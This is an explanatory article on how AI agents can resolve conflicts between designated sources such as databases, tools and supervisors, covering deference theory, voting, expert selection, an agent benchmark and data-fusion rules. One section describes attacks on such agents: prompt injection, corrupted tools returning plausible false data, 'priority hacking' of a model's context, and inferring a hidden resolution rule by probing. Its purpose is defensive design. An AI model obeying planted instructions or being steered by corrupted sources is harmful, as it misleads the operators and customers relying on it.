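# Which source of truth an AI agent should defer to when designated authorities disagree

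## What it means for designated sources to disagree

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by consulting and acting through other systems. It cannot observe most of the facts it needs, so the people who deploy it tell it where to look. A designated source is any database, tool, document, institution or person they tell the agent to treat as authoritative on some question. When designated sources contradict one another, an instruction to trust each of them does not tell the agent which to follow. The problem is much older than AI, and database engineers, courts and air-traffic authorities have all had to write rules for it.

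Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent's instructions designate the policy database as the authority on whether a refund is due, and the billing API (an interface through which one program queries another) as the authority on what the shop has charged. The agent must also follow the supervisor on shift. A customer writes that the shop charged her card $60 twice for a single order, and she asks for $60 back. The database entry for her order reads "no refund due", and the billing API lists two $60 charges a minute apart. The agent messages the supervisor, who tells it to pay the refund.

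The three sources cover different questions, so they shouldn't be counted as two votes for paying and one against. Most of the difficulty is in working out which question each source covers.

### Models, tools and context

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes general-purpose AI systems as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data. A language model is the kind that works mainly on text. When it makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it. Whatever the model knows after training is stored in those weights, where nobody can look it up or correct it line by line. In use, the model also has its context, which is text made up of its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents someone has added. It writes its reply as a continuation of that text.

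*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) notes that "agent" has no standard definition, but its working description is enough here. At each step the model either calls a tool or replies to the user. To call a tool, the model writes a request that ordinary software executes, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The result is added to the context as text, and the next step depends on it. Retrieval is the kind of tool call that fetches documents or records. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes retrieval, which adds to a model's knowledge, from tools that let the model change its surroundings. A wrong lookup does little harm if someone catches it in time, but a wrong payment may be hard to recover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent, so there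 may be nobody to catch such errors.

All of this text enters the same context, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that tool outputs typically arrive there without any explicit marking of how far to trust them. The model receives the database entry, the billing record and the supervisor's message as three stretches of text, and unless the designer has supplied a rule, it ranks them by whatever habits it learned in training. The model's own memory can also sway the answer, even though nobody designated it as an authority. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose training data from 2022 has Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister while a live news source has Keir Starmer.

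### Conflicts about facts and conflicts about instructions

Some sources that appear to conflict do not. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) provides a usable test, written for grading agents that search the web. Sources conflict in substance when they contradict each other on a core fact, differ significantly on a key number or date, or take opposing positions. Extra detail, different wording of the same fact, and compatible additions do not count as conflicts. *Conflict Handling Strategies in an Integrated Information System* (Bleiholder and Naumann, 2006) also distinguishes a contradiction, where two sources hold different values for the same property of the same thing, from an "uncertainty", where one source holds a value and the other holds none.

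The sources in the refund case might not actually disagree. If "no refund due" means only that the period for returning goods has passed, the entry is compatible with a double charge, because a returns policy does not cover billing errors. If the entry is based on a count that found only one charge, the database contradicts the API, and at least one of them is wrong. The agent cannot tell from the entry alone which meaning is correct.

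In the refund case, the supervisor's answer is a different kind of thing from the billing record. The philosopher John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) explains the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. They leave with identical lists. If the detective later realises that the man took pork chops and not bacon, he can correct his list. But if the shopper comes home with pork chops when his list says bacon, he can't fix the mistake by editing the list. The billing record is like the detective's list, which has to match what happened, while the supervisor's message is like the shopper's, which sets out what should happen.

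When two detectives' lists differ, at least one contains an error, which evidence can in principle reveal. But if two people give the shopper different lists, both can be free of error, and evidence about what is in his trolley won't tell him which to follow. He needs to know who has the right to direct him and how far that right extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) draws the same distinction. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, gives people a reason to believe something, whereas a practical authority gives them a reason to act. Practical authority also has limits. In the entry's example, a workplace manager's directions override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral.

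An agent usually has several principals, the parties whose instructions it is meant to follow: the developer that trained the model, the operator that deploys it (here the shop) and the user. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by origin, in the order system, developer, user, tool. This ranking applies only to instructions, so a billing API can rank last because the agent shouldn't take orders from billing data, yet still may be the best source on how many times the shop charged the card.

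A single message can also be both evidence and an order. If the supervisor saw the customer's bank statement before writing "pay it", the reply contains a factual claim that the agent can weigh and an order that it may have to obey. "No refund due" reads like a fact but may be the shop's standing order not to pay. An agent that mistakes an order for evidence will start weighing it against billing data. If it mistakes a data record for an order, it will act on the record even when the record contains a typing error.

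### Reporting a fact and making it so

Sources that state facts divide further into evidential and constitutive authorities. An evidential authority, such as a thermometer, reports something that holds independently of the report. If a thermometer shows 20 degrees in a freezing room, the thermometer is wrong. A constitutive authority makes something a fact by stating it. Searle describes such cases as "saying makes it so", and his examples include "You're fired" and "I appoint you chairman". These statements work only within an institution, and only when the speaker holds the right position in it.

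In football, for example, Law 5 in the FA's *The Referee* (2026) makes the referee's decisions on facts connected with play final, including whether a team has scored and what the result is. Video review can help correct a clear and obvious error over a goal, but the referee still makes the final decision. Once play has restarted, the referee may not change a decision about the restart, even on realising that it was incorrect. A television replay can therefore suggest a different score from the official one without contradicting it, because the referee's decision determines the score and the replay is evidence of where the ball went. An agent that keeps a league table should follow the referee's decision.

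An election commission's declared result is harder to classify. It is evidence about votes already cast, which the commission can miscount, but it also has legal effect. The U.S. Code's *Presidential Elections and Vacancies* (2022) combines both roles in a certificate that each state's executive must issue, listing the number of votes for each person and naming the electors the state has appointed. Congress must treat that certificate as conclusive on who the electors are, unless a court orders a new or revised one before the electors meet, which then replaces it.

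Searle puts rulings of this type in a class of their own and gives judges and umpires as examples. An umpire who calls a runner out makes a claim that can be false, but the runner is out for the purposes of the game either way. Searle argues that institutions need such rulings because disputes over the facts have to end before the next step can happen. For an agent, "who won?" can therefore mean either who was certified as the winner or who won the count. An agent compiling a list of electors should follow the certificate, but it would be circular for an agent auditing the count to take the certificate as proof that the count was right.

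The refund case has the same structure. If the supervisor has the power to approve refunds, the reply makes it true that this refund has been approved, but not that the shop charged the card twice. An official label doesn't change what kind of source something is, either. A billing platform can hold a wrong number even if the company has named it the system of record, the official holder of billing data.

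### Four kinds of response

A designer can handle a conflict in roughly four ways. Bleiholder and Naumann list versions of most of them under nicknames that are easier to remember than the formal terms.

A precedence rule puts the sources in a fixed order, and the higher one wins whenever two conflict. Bleiholder and Naumann call this "trust your friends": someone decides once which source to trust, and the system applies that choice to every value, whether or not there is a conflict. The refund agent might use the billing API's value over the database's for anything to do with charges. A fixed order often suits instructions, since it can reflect who has the right to decide. For facts, it gives the wrong answer whenever the preferred source is wrong, even if the other is right. *MemToC* (2026) lists ordinary ways for that to happen: a tool can be stale, misconfigured, or return the record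 of the wrong entity. That work concerns conflicts between a tool and a model's memory, but the same reasoning applies to any two sources, since either, both or neither may be right. The system may also never notice the error, because it can apply the rule without checking the lower-ranked source.

An aggregation rule computes one answer from all the sources. A majority vote picks a value that at least one source gave. An average can produce a value that no source gave, which is reasonable for temperatures but not for the refund case, where averaging one charge and two charges gives 1.5 charges. Aggregation needs sources that answer the same question and whose errors are independent. Suppose three sources answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 percent. If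 all three copy from one upstream record that is wrong one time in ten, the vote is wrong 10 percent of the time, and all three sources give the same wrong answer. This is called a common-cause failure. In the refund case, a supervisor who answers after glancing at the same billing data adds no evidence to what the API has already given.

The designer may instead have the agent look for an independent check, meaning evidence that the disagreeing sources cannot influence, such as a statement from the customer's bank. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) includes a similar instruction for search agents: when a result conflicts with what the agent has reason to believe, it should send a substantively different query, aimed at a different source. This approach works only if such evidence exists and the agent can get it in time. It can also fail because a check only looks independent.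 The customer's account page on the shop's website also shows two charges, but this confirms nothing if the page draws on the billing system. Even an independent check can settle only the factual part of a dispute, since a bank statement cannot show whether the supervisor may override the refund policy.

That leaves abstention, which is declining to answer or act, and escalation, which is passing the conflict to a person or a higher body. Bleiholder and Naumann's "pass it on" strategy gives the user all the conflicting values. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is stricter, requiring an agent to tell the user that the sources disagree and to hold off any disputed action. These responses work well only when waiting does little harm and somebody else is better placed to decide, and often neither is true. In the refund case, the shop keeps the customer's $60 while the agent waits, so abstaining amounts to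 a temporary refusal. The obvious person to ask about the refund is also already a party to the disagreement. And if an agent escalates every discrepancy, its supervisors will learn to approve without reading.

Working systems will probably combine these approaches. The shop might defer to the billing API for small sums, require a bank statement for larger ones, and have a manager decide any remaining cases.

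### Knowing the rule means knowing what to corrupt

The errors so far have been accidents, but some people who write to a refund agent will be trying to get money they aren't owed. If they know which rule the agent follows, they know what to attack. If the billing API prevails, the billing record is the best target, and the shop gains little from guarding its policy database. Under majority rule, an attacker must corrupt two of the three sources, or one thing that two of them depend on. If the supervisor's word is enough, an attacker only needs to forge a convincing message. If the agent abstains whenever sources disagree, someone can block a payment by making any one source disagree.

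The best-known attack on agents of this kind is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a document or tool output and the model follows them as if a principal had written them. OpenAI's ranking of instructions is partly a defence against it. Neither the ranking nor other defences against planted instructions help when the planted material contains no instructions. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) considers this case, with corrupted tools that return plausible but wrong data. Tang and colleagues describe a broader attack, which they call "priority hacking", in which the attacker shapes a model's context so that the model's own priorities lead it to do what the attacker wants. They propose that the model verify its context against a trustworthy outside source, which helps only as long as the attacker cannot reach that source too.

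The possibility of attack also makes a source's track record a less reliable guide. A source that has been right 99 times in 100 in ordinary use may be wrong every time once somebody profits from making it wrong. A rule that always follows the most accurate source can therefore be the best available against accidents and the easiest to defeat on purpose, since the attacker has only one source to corrupt. Keeping the rule secret is weak protection, because a patient attacker can often infer it by sending requests and watching which ones succeed. Secrecy is also sometimes impossible. For example, a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, typically exposes in publicly readable code which oracles, or suppliers of outside facts, it relies on.

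## Two weather forecasters: whether one can defer to both

In the simplest conflict between designated sources, two evidential authorities give different numbers in answer to the same question. J. Dmitri Gallow's *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* (2018) is about such a case. Al and Bert are local weather forecasters, both quite reliable, who each announce a probability of rain. They usually agree, partly because they talk first, but sometimes they don't. A listener wants to decide how to respond to today's forecasts before seeing them. An agent's designer is in much the same position, because the rule has to be written before any particular conflict comes up.

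### Four modest wishes that cannot all hold

Write A for Al's forecast, B for Bert's, and P for the listener's own probabilities. Gallow's listener wants the following:

- to allow that the forecasts may differ: P(A = B) < 1;
- to adopt Al's forecast on learning it alone: P(rain | A = a) = a, for every a;
- to adopt Bert's forecast on learning it alone: P(rain | B = b) = b, for every b;
- to take a weighted average on learning both: P(rain | A = a, B = b) = wa + (1 − w)b, for every a and b, with a fixed weight w strictly between 0 and 1.

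Gallow proved that no probability function satisfies all four. If there are finitely many possible forecasts, the result covers every ordinary probability function. If there are infinitely many, he adds two technical assumptions (countable additivity and conglomerability) so that averaging over cases still works.

Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *How to serve two epistemic masters* (2019) gives the intuition. Suppose neither forecaster ever goes below 0.01, and Al forecasts 0.01. Bert's forecast must then be at least 0.01. If there is any chance that it's higher, the expected average of the two forecasts is above 0.01. So a listener who plans to average them should assign a probability above 0.01 after hearing only Al's forecast, which contradicts the plan to adopt Al's number.

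The proof generalises this. Suppose the listener knows Al's forecast but not Bert's. The listener's probability of rain must equal the average of what it would become after hearing Bert:

a = wa + (1 − w) E[B | A = a]

Here E[B | A = a] is the forecast the listener expects from Bert when Al's forecast is a. Since w is less than 1, it follows that E[B | A = a] = a. Since w is also greater than 0, the same argument with the names swapped gives E[A | B = b] = b, so each forecast has to be an unbiased predictor of the other.

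From E[B | A] = A it follows that E[AB] = E[A²], and from E[A | B] = B that E[AB] = E[B²]. Therefore

E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] − 2E[AB] + E[B²] = 0

A square is never negative, so it can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. The listener must therefore be certain that Al and Bert will never differ.

Neither a more sophisticated average nor more forecasters would solve the problem. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, which shares its title with Schwarz's post, extend the result to every rule that gives a value strictly between two forecasts when they differ and the shared value when they match, provided there are finitely many possible forecasts. *A Trilemma about Deference, Judgment Aggregation and Disagreement* extends it to any finite number of experts.

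### What the proof assumes when the forecasters agree

The averaging condition applies to every pair of forecasts, including equal ones. If Al and Bert both forecast x, the listener has to believe x. Gallow notes that his own worked example, in which each forecast is 1/3 or 2/3, uses the averaging condition only where the two agree, and he finds it implausible to deny that agreement on x should yield x. But consider forecasters who use the same two values and have this record over 18 days:

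| Al's forecast | Bert's forecast | Rainy days | Dry days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4 | 1 |

Al forecasts 1/3 on nine days, and it rains on three of them. He forecasts 2/3 on the other nine, and it rains on six. Bert does equally well, so a listener can defer to either. When they differ, it rains half the time, which is the simple average of their forecasts. Everything on the listener's list holds except on days when they agree. When both forecast 1/3, it rains only one day in five, because each has seen different evidence against rain and the two pieces together make a stronger case than either alone.

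Whether one can defer to a source also depends on the range of the other source's answers, which Wroński and Gyenis find troubling. In their example, a parent asks two kindergarten teachers whether a child ate a cookie containing peanut butter. Dan remembers only the cookie's colour and always answers 0.4 or 0.6, while Eve remembers only its shape and always answers 0.3 or 0.7. They never give the same number. When Eve answers 0.3, any average with Dan's number is above 0.3, so a parent who averages the two answers cannot defer to Eve, but can still defer to Dan.

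Statisticians have met the same problem in practice when combining forecasts. They call a forecaster calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), an average of well-calibrated forecasts may be poorly calibrated, and it tends towards under-confidence as the forecasts diverge. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes one remedy, the beta-transformed pool, which averages the forecasts and passes the result through an adjustable curve. In the 18-day record, the curve would have to turn an average of 1/3 into 1/5.

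This matters less when the sources rarely differ. Wroński and Gyenis also construct two forecasters who differ only 4 percent of the time, and a listener who averages their forecasts can trust one exactly and the other to within 0.002. The theorem alone is therefore a weak reason to stop averaging sources that nearly always match, and the gap between 1/3 and 1/5 is a better reason.

### Ranking one forecaster above the other

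If w = 1, the listener follows Al whenever both forecasts are available, and Bert only when Al's is missing. The proof does not rule out this precedence rule, because the equation for Al reduces to a = a, which puts no constraint on Bert. The only remaining condition is E[A | B = b] = b, meaning that when Bert's forecast is b, Al's must average b.

That condition holds when Al knows everything Bert knows, and more, and reasons well from it. Suppose Bert forecasts 0.6 from a satellite image. Al has the same image and a radar reading, which moves his forecast up to 0.9 half the time and down to 0.3 the other half. A listener who has heard only Bert should believe 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3, but one who has heard both should believe Al and ignore Bert.

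*Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) has a cleaner example. Carmen takes one marble from an urn of 50, half white and half black, and marks it with invisible ink. She puts it in a jar with 19 others and shows the jar to one expert. Then she takes out ten unmarked marbles at random and shows the jar to a second expert. If the first expert sees 15 white marbles out of 20, that expert's probability that the marked marble is white is 0.75. If the second sees 6 out of 10, it's 0.6. A listener who hears both numbers should believe 0.6 rather than average them, because the marked marble is among the ten the second expert saw and the earlier count adds nothing.

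Gallow suspects that the mistake is wanting to defer to each forecaster individually. He suggests that in some situations the listener may defer to neither, or one expert may trump the other. In his example of trumping, it rains half the time whatever Bert forecasts, so the listener stops deferring to Bert even when Bert's is the only forecast available. Schwarz also holds that trumping rules out deference to the lower-ranked expert. This is true of forecasters who each know something the other doesn't, but not of Carmen's experts. If Bert has evidence of his own, a listener who ranks Al first ignores it.

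### Combining the evidence behind the forecasts

Weatherson replies to Gallow that deferring to two experts can be rational, and that the right way to combine their opinions depends on how their evidence is related. Suppose Carmen changes the procedure so that, after the first expert has looked at a jar of ten marbles, she returns the nine unmarked ones to the urn and draws nine new ones for the second expert. Each jar now provides separate evidence. A listener who hears the two experts' probabilities can work out how many white marbles each expert saw and apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

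The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1 − p). If the listener starts at 0.5, the combined odds are the two experts' odds multiplied together. A forecast of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1 and a forecast of 0.7 is 7 to 3. Their product is 28 to 3, or a probability of about 0.90. For forecasts y and z the formula is

yz / (yz + (1 − y)(1 − z))

With forecasts of 0.8 and 0.3, the odds are 12 to 7, which is a probability of about 0.63. Simple averaging would give 0.55 here and 0.75 in the earlier example. No average could reach the 0.90 in that example, because 0.90 is higher than both of its forecasts.

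The formula requires the forecasts to be independent given the outcome. This means that among rainy days alone, and among dry days alone, Al's forecast must not help to predict Bert's. Across all days, the two forecasts will still rise and fall together because both follow the weather.

The starting probability matters too. Both forecasts already take it into account, so a listener who starts at r has to divide out the extra copy:

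yz(1 − r) / (yz(1 − r) + (1 − y)(1 − z)r)

Suppose both forecasters give 0.3. In a place where it rains half the time, each has found evidence against rain, and the combined answer is 0.16. Where it rains on one day in five, each has found evidence for rain, and the combined answer is 0.42. An agent that doesn't know the base rate cannot tell whether the right answer is above or below 0.3. Ignoring the base rate can also make multiplying odds look like a worse method than it is. Wroński and Gyenis object that multiplying odds sometimes rules out trusting a forecaster whom averaging would allow. In their example, one forecaster only answers 0.7 or 0.8 and the other only answers 0.6 or 0.9. They use the formula for a starting probability of 0.5, but a listener who trusts a forecaster who never goes below 0.7 cannot consistently start at 0.5. With a starting probability of 0.75 and the formula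 above, the listener can trust both.

Now suppose Bert merely copies Al. If both report 0.8, the combined forecast should also be 0.8, because there is only one piece of evidence. Multiplying the odds would give 16 to 1, or 0.94. Real forecasters usually fall between copying and independence, as Al and Bert do. For these cases, Weatherson offers an approximation that mixes the independent formula with a geometric average, depending on how much evidence the experts share. If they report 0.8 and 0.7 and share half their evidence, it gives about 0.83.

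Weatherson also considers a listener who knows that one expert is better informed but not which. In his marble version, the best response is roughly to adopt whichever view is further from the starting point, so 0.4 and 0.8 combine to 0.8, because a rational expert with a strong view probably has strong evidence. This rule depends on both experts being honest and competent. It would be a poor one for an agent whose sources may be corrupt, since whoever controlled one source could override the other by reporting 0.99.

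### Votes and weights

Many sources answer only yes or no. If three such sources are independent and each is right 90 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 97.2 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. With five, it is right 99.1 percent of the time. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) traces the general result to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If independent voters are each right with the same probability above one half, the accuracy of their majority vote rises toward certainty as the group grows. If that probability is below one half, a larger group does worse.

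When sources differ in accuracy, a simple majority vote wastes information. If the two answers are equally likely at the start and the sources are independent, the best rule is a weighted vote in which a source with accuracy p gets the weight log(p/(1 − p)). Shapley and Grofman credit this rule to earlier work by Shapley and also cite Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Adding the logarithms of odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds, so this rule applies the forecasters' formula to votes.

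In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three sources have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. Their weights, in natural logarithms, are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The best source outweighs the other two together, so it should decide every case alone. It is right 70 percent of the time, against 67.3 percent for a majority vote. If the weakest source improves to 0.65, its weight rises to 0.62, and the other two sources can outvote the best one. A simple majority then becomes the best rule, at 71.9 percent. Winning a weighted vote doesn't justify much confidence. When the best source in the original trio disagrees with the other two, it is right only 56 percent of the time.

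Whether following the majority improves accuracy depends on how the sources' errors are related. Suppose three sources are each right 90 percent of the time, but whenever one is wrong, exactly one other is wrong too. If each of the three possible pairs is wrong together in 5 percent of cases, the majority is wrong 15 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for any single source.

*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) studies how to decide when each source's accuracy is known but the relation between their errors is not. For a yes-or-no decision about a yes-or-no fact, it proves that using the single most useful source and ignoring the rest gives the best guaranteed result. Its example is a Covid treatment for patients who are equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treating a Covid patient is worth 30, and treating a flu patient is worth −20.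 A cough appears in 90 percent of Covid patients and half of flu patients, while a fever appears in half of Covid patients and 90 percent of flu patients. Treating everyone who coughs is worth ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient, and treating everyone without a fever is worth 6.5. No rule that uses both symptoms guarantees more than 8.5. If there is also a flu treatment with the payoffs reversed, the best rule uses cough to decide the Covid treatment and fever to decide the flu treatment.

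This is a good argument for precedence rules, and in particular for a ranking that changes with the question, but it applies to the worst case. If a designer has good evidence that three sources err independently, using a precedence rule would lower accuracy from 97.2 percent to 90 percent.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Setting log-odds weights requires knowing how accurate each source is. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call the assumption that this is known very restrictive. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks how a novice, who cannot judge the disputed question directly, could get such knowledge. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, third parties' assessments of them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track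 records. An agent can get some of these much more easily than others.

People often give arguments, and documents often contain them, unlike databases. Goldman thinks a novice who cannot check the premises may still notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Quick and polished replies are weaker evidence, because skilled debaters can produce them without knowing more. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), a reply to Goldman that argues for giving up the problem, distinguishes judging the testifiers' reliability from judging the issue oneself, and considers the latter extremely unpromising for a layperson. The distinction is less sharp for an agent, which may be a novice about a shop's billing records but quite capable of checking a proof or a piece of code.

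An agent can easily find sources that agree, but it is harder to tell whether their agreement is evidence. Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and uses Bayes' theorem to show that their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. The same is true if a follower agrees with the guru 80 percent of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong. A second source's agreement helps only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. To judge that, the agent has to know where each source gets its information, which a tool's bare answer rarely includes.

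Third-party assessment is the only kind of evidence an agent always has, because an operator vouches for a source by designating it. But when the operator has designated both conflicting sources, the agent can't choose between them on that basis alone.

A source's interests are often easy to discover. An agent can usually find out, for example, whether a page about a product belongs to its seller. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing the interests helps less when both sides have something to gain. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, considers harder cases, in which every expert may be biased or the listener cannot tell which ones are.

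Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice can check some of an expert's answers because some questions get easier with time. In 2000, only someone with the right training could work out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and check. A novice can check a weather forecast within a day.

An agent handling a single refund has no such record, but the shop's designer could compile one from old disputes that a bank later settled. If it covers both sources on the same cases, it will also show how often both are wrong at once, which can't be worked out from each source's accuracy alone. The record will be only as representative as the disputes in it. If staff investigate only when a customer complains, it will contain many double charges and hardly any orders that the shop forgot to charge for.

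## Company databases that record the same deal differently

Log-odds weights are of little use to a company that has never measured how accurate its databases are. Companies often designate a system for each kind of data instead, such as one for sales figures and another for support tickets. New employees soon learn which system to use, but an agent starts without that knowledge. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents using models available in September 2026 could work it out from the company's own records.

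The researchers work for Eon, whose product generates fictional companies for tests of this kind. Code creates each company's customers, contracts, deals, support tickets, recorded calls and documents from a short specification and a random seed. The agent gets this data through simulators of business products: Salesforce and HubSpot for customer and sales records, Zendesk for support tickets, and Jira for engineering tasks. Code also computes the exact answer to every question, without a language model. The company in this experiment is a financial-technology firm with 250 customers and 2,500 deals in Salesforce. HubSpot holds copies of 2,464 of those deals, and some copies show a different amount or closing date.

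Twelve agents took part. Each combined one of six models with one of two agent programs, the software that connects a model to its tools. Only one of the programs let the model run code. Each agent answered eight questions three times. All eight depend on a fact that no question or document states, although other records give evidence for it:

| Where the evidence lies | Questions | Correct runs |
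|---|---|---|
| A remark on a recorded call | 4 | 54 of 144 |
| The rows of an old sales report | 1 | 12 of 36 |
| A property that names the system of record | 1 | 7 of 36 |
| The last day on which each renewal offer held | 1 | 1 of 36 |
| The day on which an old project stopped changing | 1 | 0 of 36 |

The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 without code, was right in 18 of its 24 runs, while four of the six models were right in at most 6 with either program. Computing was not the main difficulty, since the four strongest models, when they could run code, correctly answered 22 to 25 of a separate set of 27 questions for which the question or a company document stated every rule.

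### One deal, two amounts

Salesforce and HubSpot recorded different amounts and closing dates for a deal with a customer called Berylpeak Labs. The agent had to report which amount the company had committed in its sales forecast, and for which fiscal quarter. Suppose Salesforce had $80,000 closing in June and HubSpot had $95,000 closing in August. The agent should take both the amount and the quarter from Salesforce, because a property in the HubSpot record lists Salesforce as the system of record. Other methods wouldn't settle the conflict, since neither amount is more plausible, a vote between two systems is a tie, and nobody committed to the average.

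This question is about the company's own commitment, and the property settles it because a company can decide which system holds its commitments. Salesforce is therefore close to a constitutive authority on what the company has committed to. It would be only an evidential authority on what Berylpeak had agreed to pay, and a signed contract would be better evidence.

Claude Fable 5.1 was right in all six of its runs, three with each program. GPT-6 Astra was right in one of six, and the other four models were wrong in all 24 of theirs. A strong model can find a named authority and follow it, but most of these models failed to, even though the label was on one of the two disputed records. Picking a system at random would give the right amount half the time, so 7 in 36 is surprisingly low. Part of the reason may be that a run counted as correct only if the quarter was right too. Some runs also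 ended without an answer. Across the eight questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 with code hit its turn limit in 19 of 24 runs. The researchers did not keep the agents' answers, so nobody can tell how many runs chose HubSpot's amount.

### Evidence that names no record

In the other two questions about competing records, nothing identified the correct one. One question asked which engineer had the most open tasks on the roadmap, and Jira held two roadmap projects, an old one that was no longer updated and a live one. The other asked which renewal offer a customer called Evidora Logistics had signed, and the company's files held several rounds of the offer with different price increases. Each offer had an expiry date for its price, and only one was still valid on the day of signing.

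The 12 agents answered these two questions correctly in only one of 72 runs. (The paper's abstract gives 84 runs, but 12 agents trying each question three times makes 72.) The correct answer came from GPT-5.6 Luna and may have been luck, since that model got nothing else right in 48 runs.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra searched least on these questions, averaging between 7 and 17 tool calls, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six. They never abstained on these questions, although GPT-6 Astra abstained in 10 of its 48 runs overall. Gruenbaum and colleagues think the agents read the record that the question seemed to point to, found a plausible value and stopped. If that's right, neither a better rule for resolving conflicts nor an instruction to escalate them would have helped, because the agents never noticed that a second roadmap disagreed with the first.

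The experiment covers one generated company, with only 24 runs per agent. The 95 percent confidence intervals are up to 37 percentage points wide, so most differences between agents could be due to chance. A score of 1 in 72 is too low to be explained by the small number of runs, but it comes from two questions. Nobody has measured how well a person would do with the same records, and a real employee could ask a colleague.

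Abstaining also counted as an error, because every question had an answer. But a company might much prefer an agent that asks "I found two roadmaps, which one do you use?" to one that names the wrong engineer, so the overall scores understate how useful a cautious agent would be. Giving credit for abstaining would not have helped the two strongest models on the two hardest questions, though, because they never abstained on them.

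The researchers suggest giving agents a written store of the facts that employees learn in their first weeks, such as which system holds the committed amount and which day the roadmap moved. They have not yet tested this. Such facts probably belong in the agent's instructions rather than in a label on the record, since most models overlooked a label on a disputed record.

### How data engineers choose which value wins

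Engineers who combine databases have long had to write such facts down as rules. The simplest rule names a system of record for each kind of data. Amazon Web Services applies this to agents in its guidance *AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information*. It tells builders to have the agent query the authoritative source for prices, inventory and system status instead of relying on a stored copy. It also recommends recording when each document entered the agent's knowledge base and flagging those that have become too old.

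One system is rarely the most reliable source for every field, so engineers often assign an authoritative source to each field separately. *Data Fusion*, a 2009 conference tutorial by Dong and Naumann, gives the examples of taking a person's date of birth from the motor-vehicle authority and the name of a company's chief executive from the US securities regulator. For an address, the tutorial suggests using the most recent value, and for a rating, the majority's. If two records disagree on a person's gender, it suggests exporting both values for someone to review.

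Real products work in a similar way. HubSpot offers four rules for keeping its records in step with Salesforce, and an administrator chooses one for each pair of matching fields:

| Rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Always use Salesforce | Salesforce's value overwrites HubSpot's, and HubSpot never sends a value back |
| Prefer Salesforce unless blank | The same, except that HubSpot can fill an empty Salesforce field |
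| Two-way | The most recent value overwrites the other |
| Don't sync | Each system keeps its own value |

A new rule doesn't change existing values until someone resynchronises the records, so an agent that compares Salesforce and HubSpot may find a conflict that the company believes it has already resolved. The first time a contact's field synchronises, it starts from the Salesforce value, which can overwrite a newer one in HubSpot.

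When a company has several records for one customer, for example after buying a competitor, it can use master data management software to group the records that seem to describe the same customer and build one "golden record" from each group. Survivorship rules decide which source supplies each field. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (Shaik, Sultana and Shaik, 2026) proposes such rules for merging two companies' Salesforce systems. Each field takes the most recently modified value that isn't empty, and if two values are equally recent, it takes the buyer's. Suppose the buyer's record has an email address and a phone number, both last edited in March, and the acquired company's record has a different phone number, edited in May, and no email address. The golden record takes the acquired company's phone number and the buyer's email address.

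The same design does not merge deals. Two deals with one customer are separate transactions, so the software keeps both and only relinks them to the golden record. It also stores a table that links every old record to its golden record, so that someone who doubts a value can trace it back.

Choosing field by field can produce a combination that no source contains. An agent that took the Berylpeak amount from Salesforce and the quarter from HubSpot would report a commitment that nobody made. Dong and Naumann list a function for this problem that makes the choice in one column depend on the choice in another, as with a city and its postcode. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines aviation accident records from many countries, goes further by keeping the whole record from the highest-ranked source and using other records only to fill its gaps. The details then mostly fit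 one investigator's account, but better values in other records are lost. The one exception is that the combined record reports the aircraft as a total loss if any of the source records does.

### When the newest value is the wrong one

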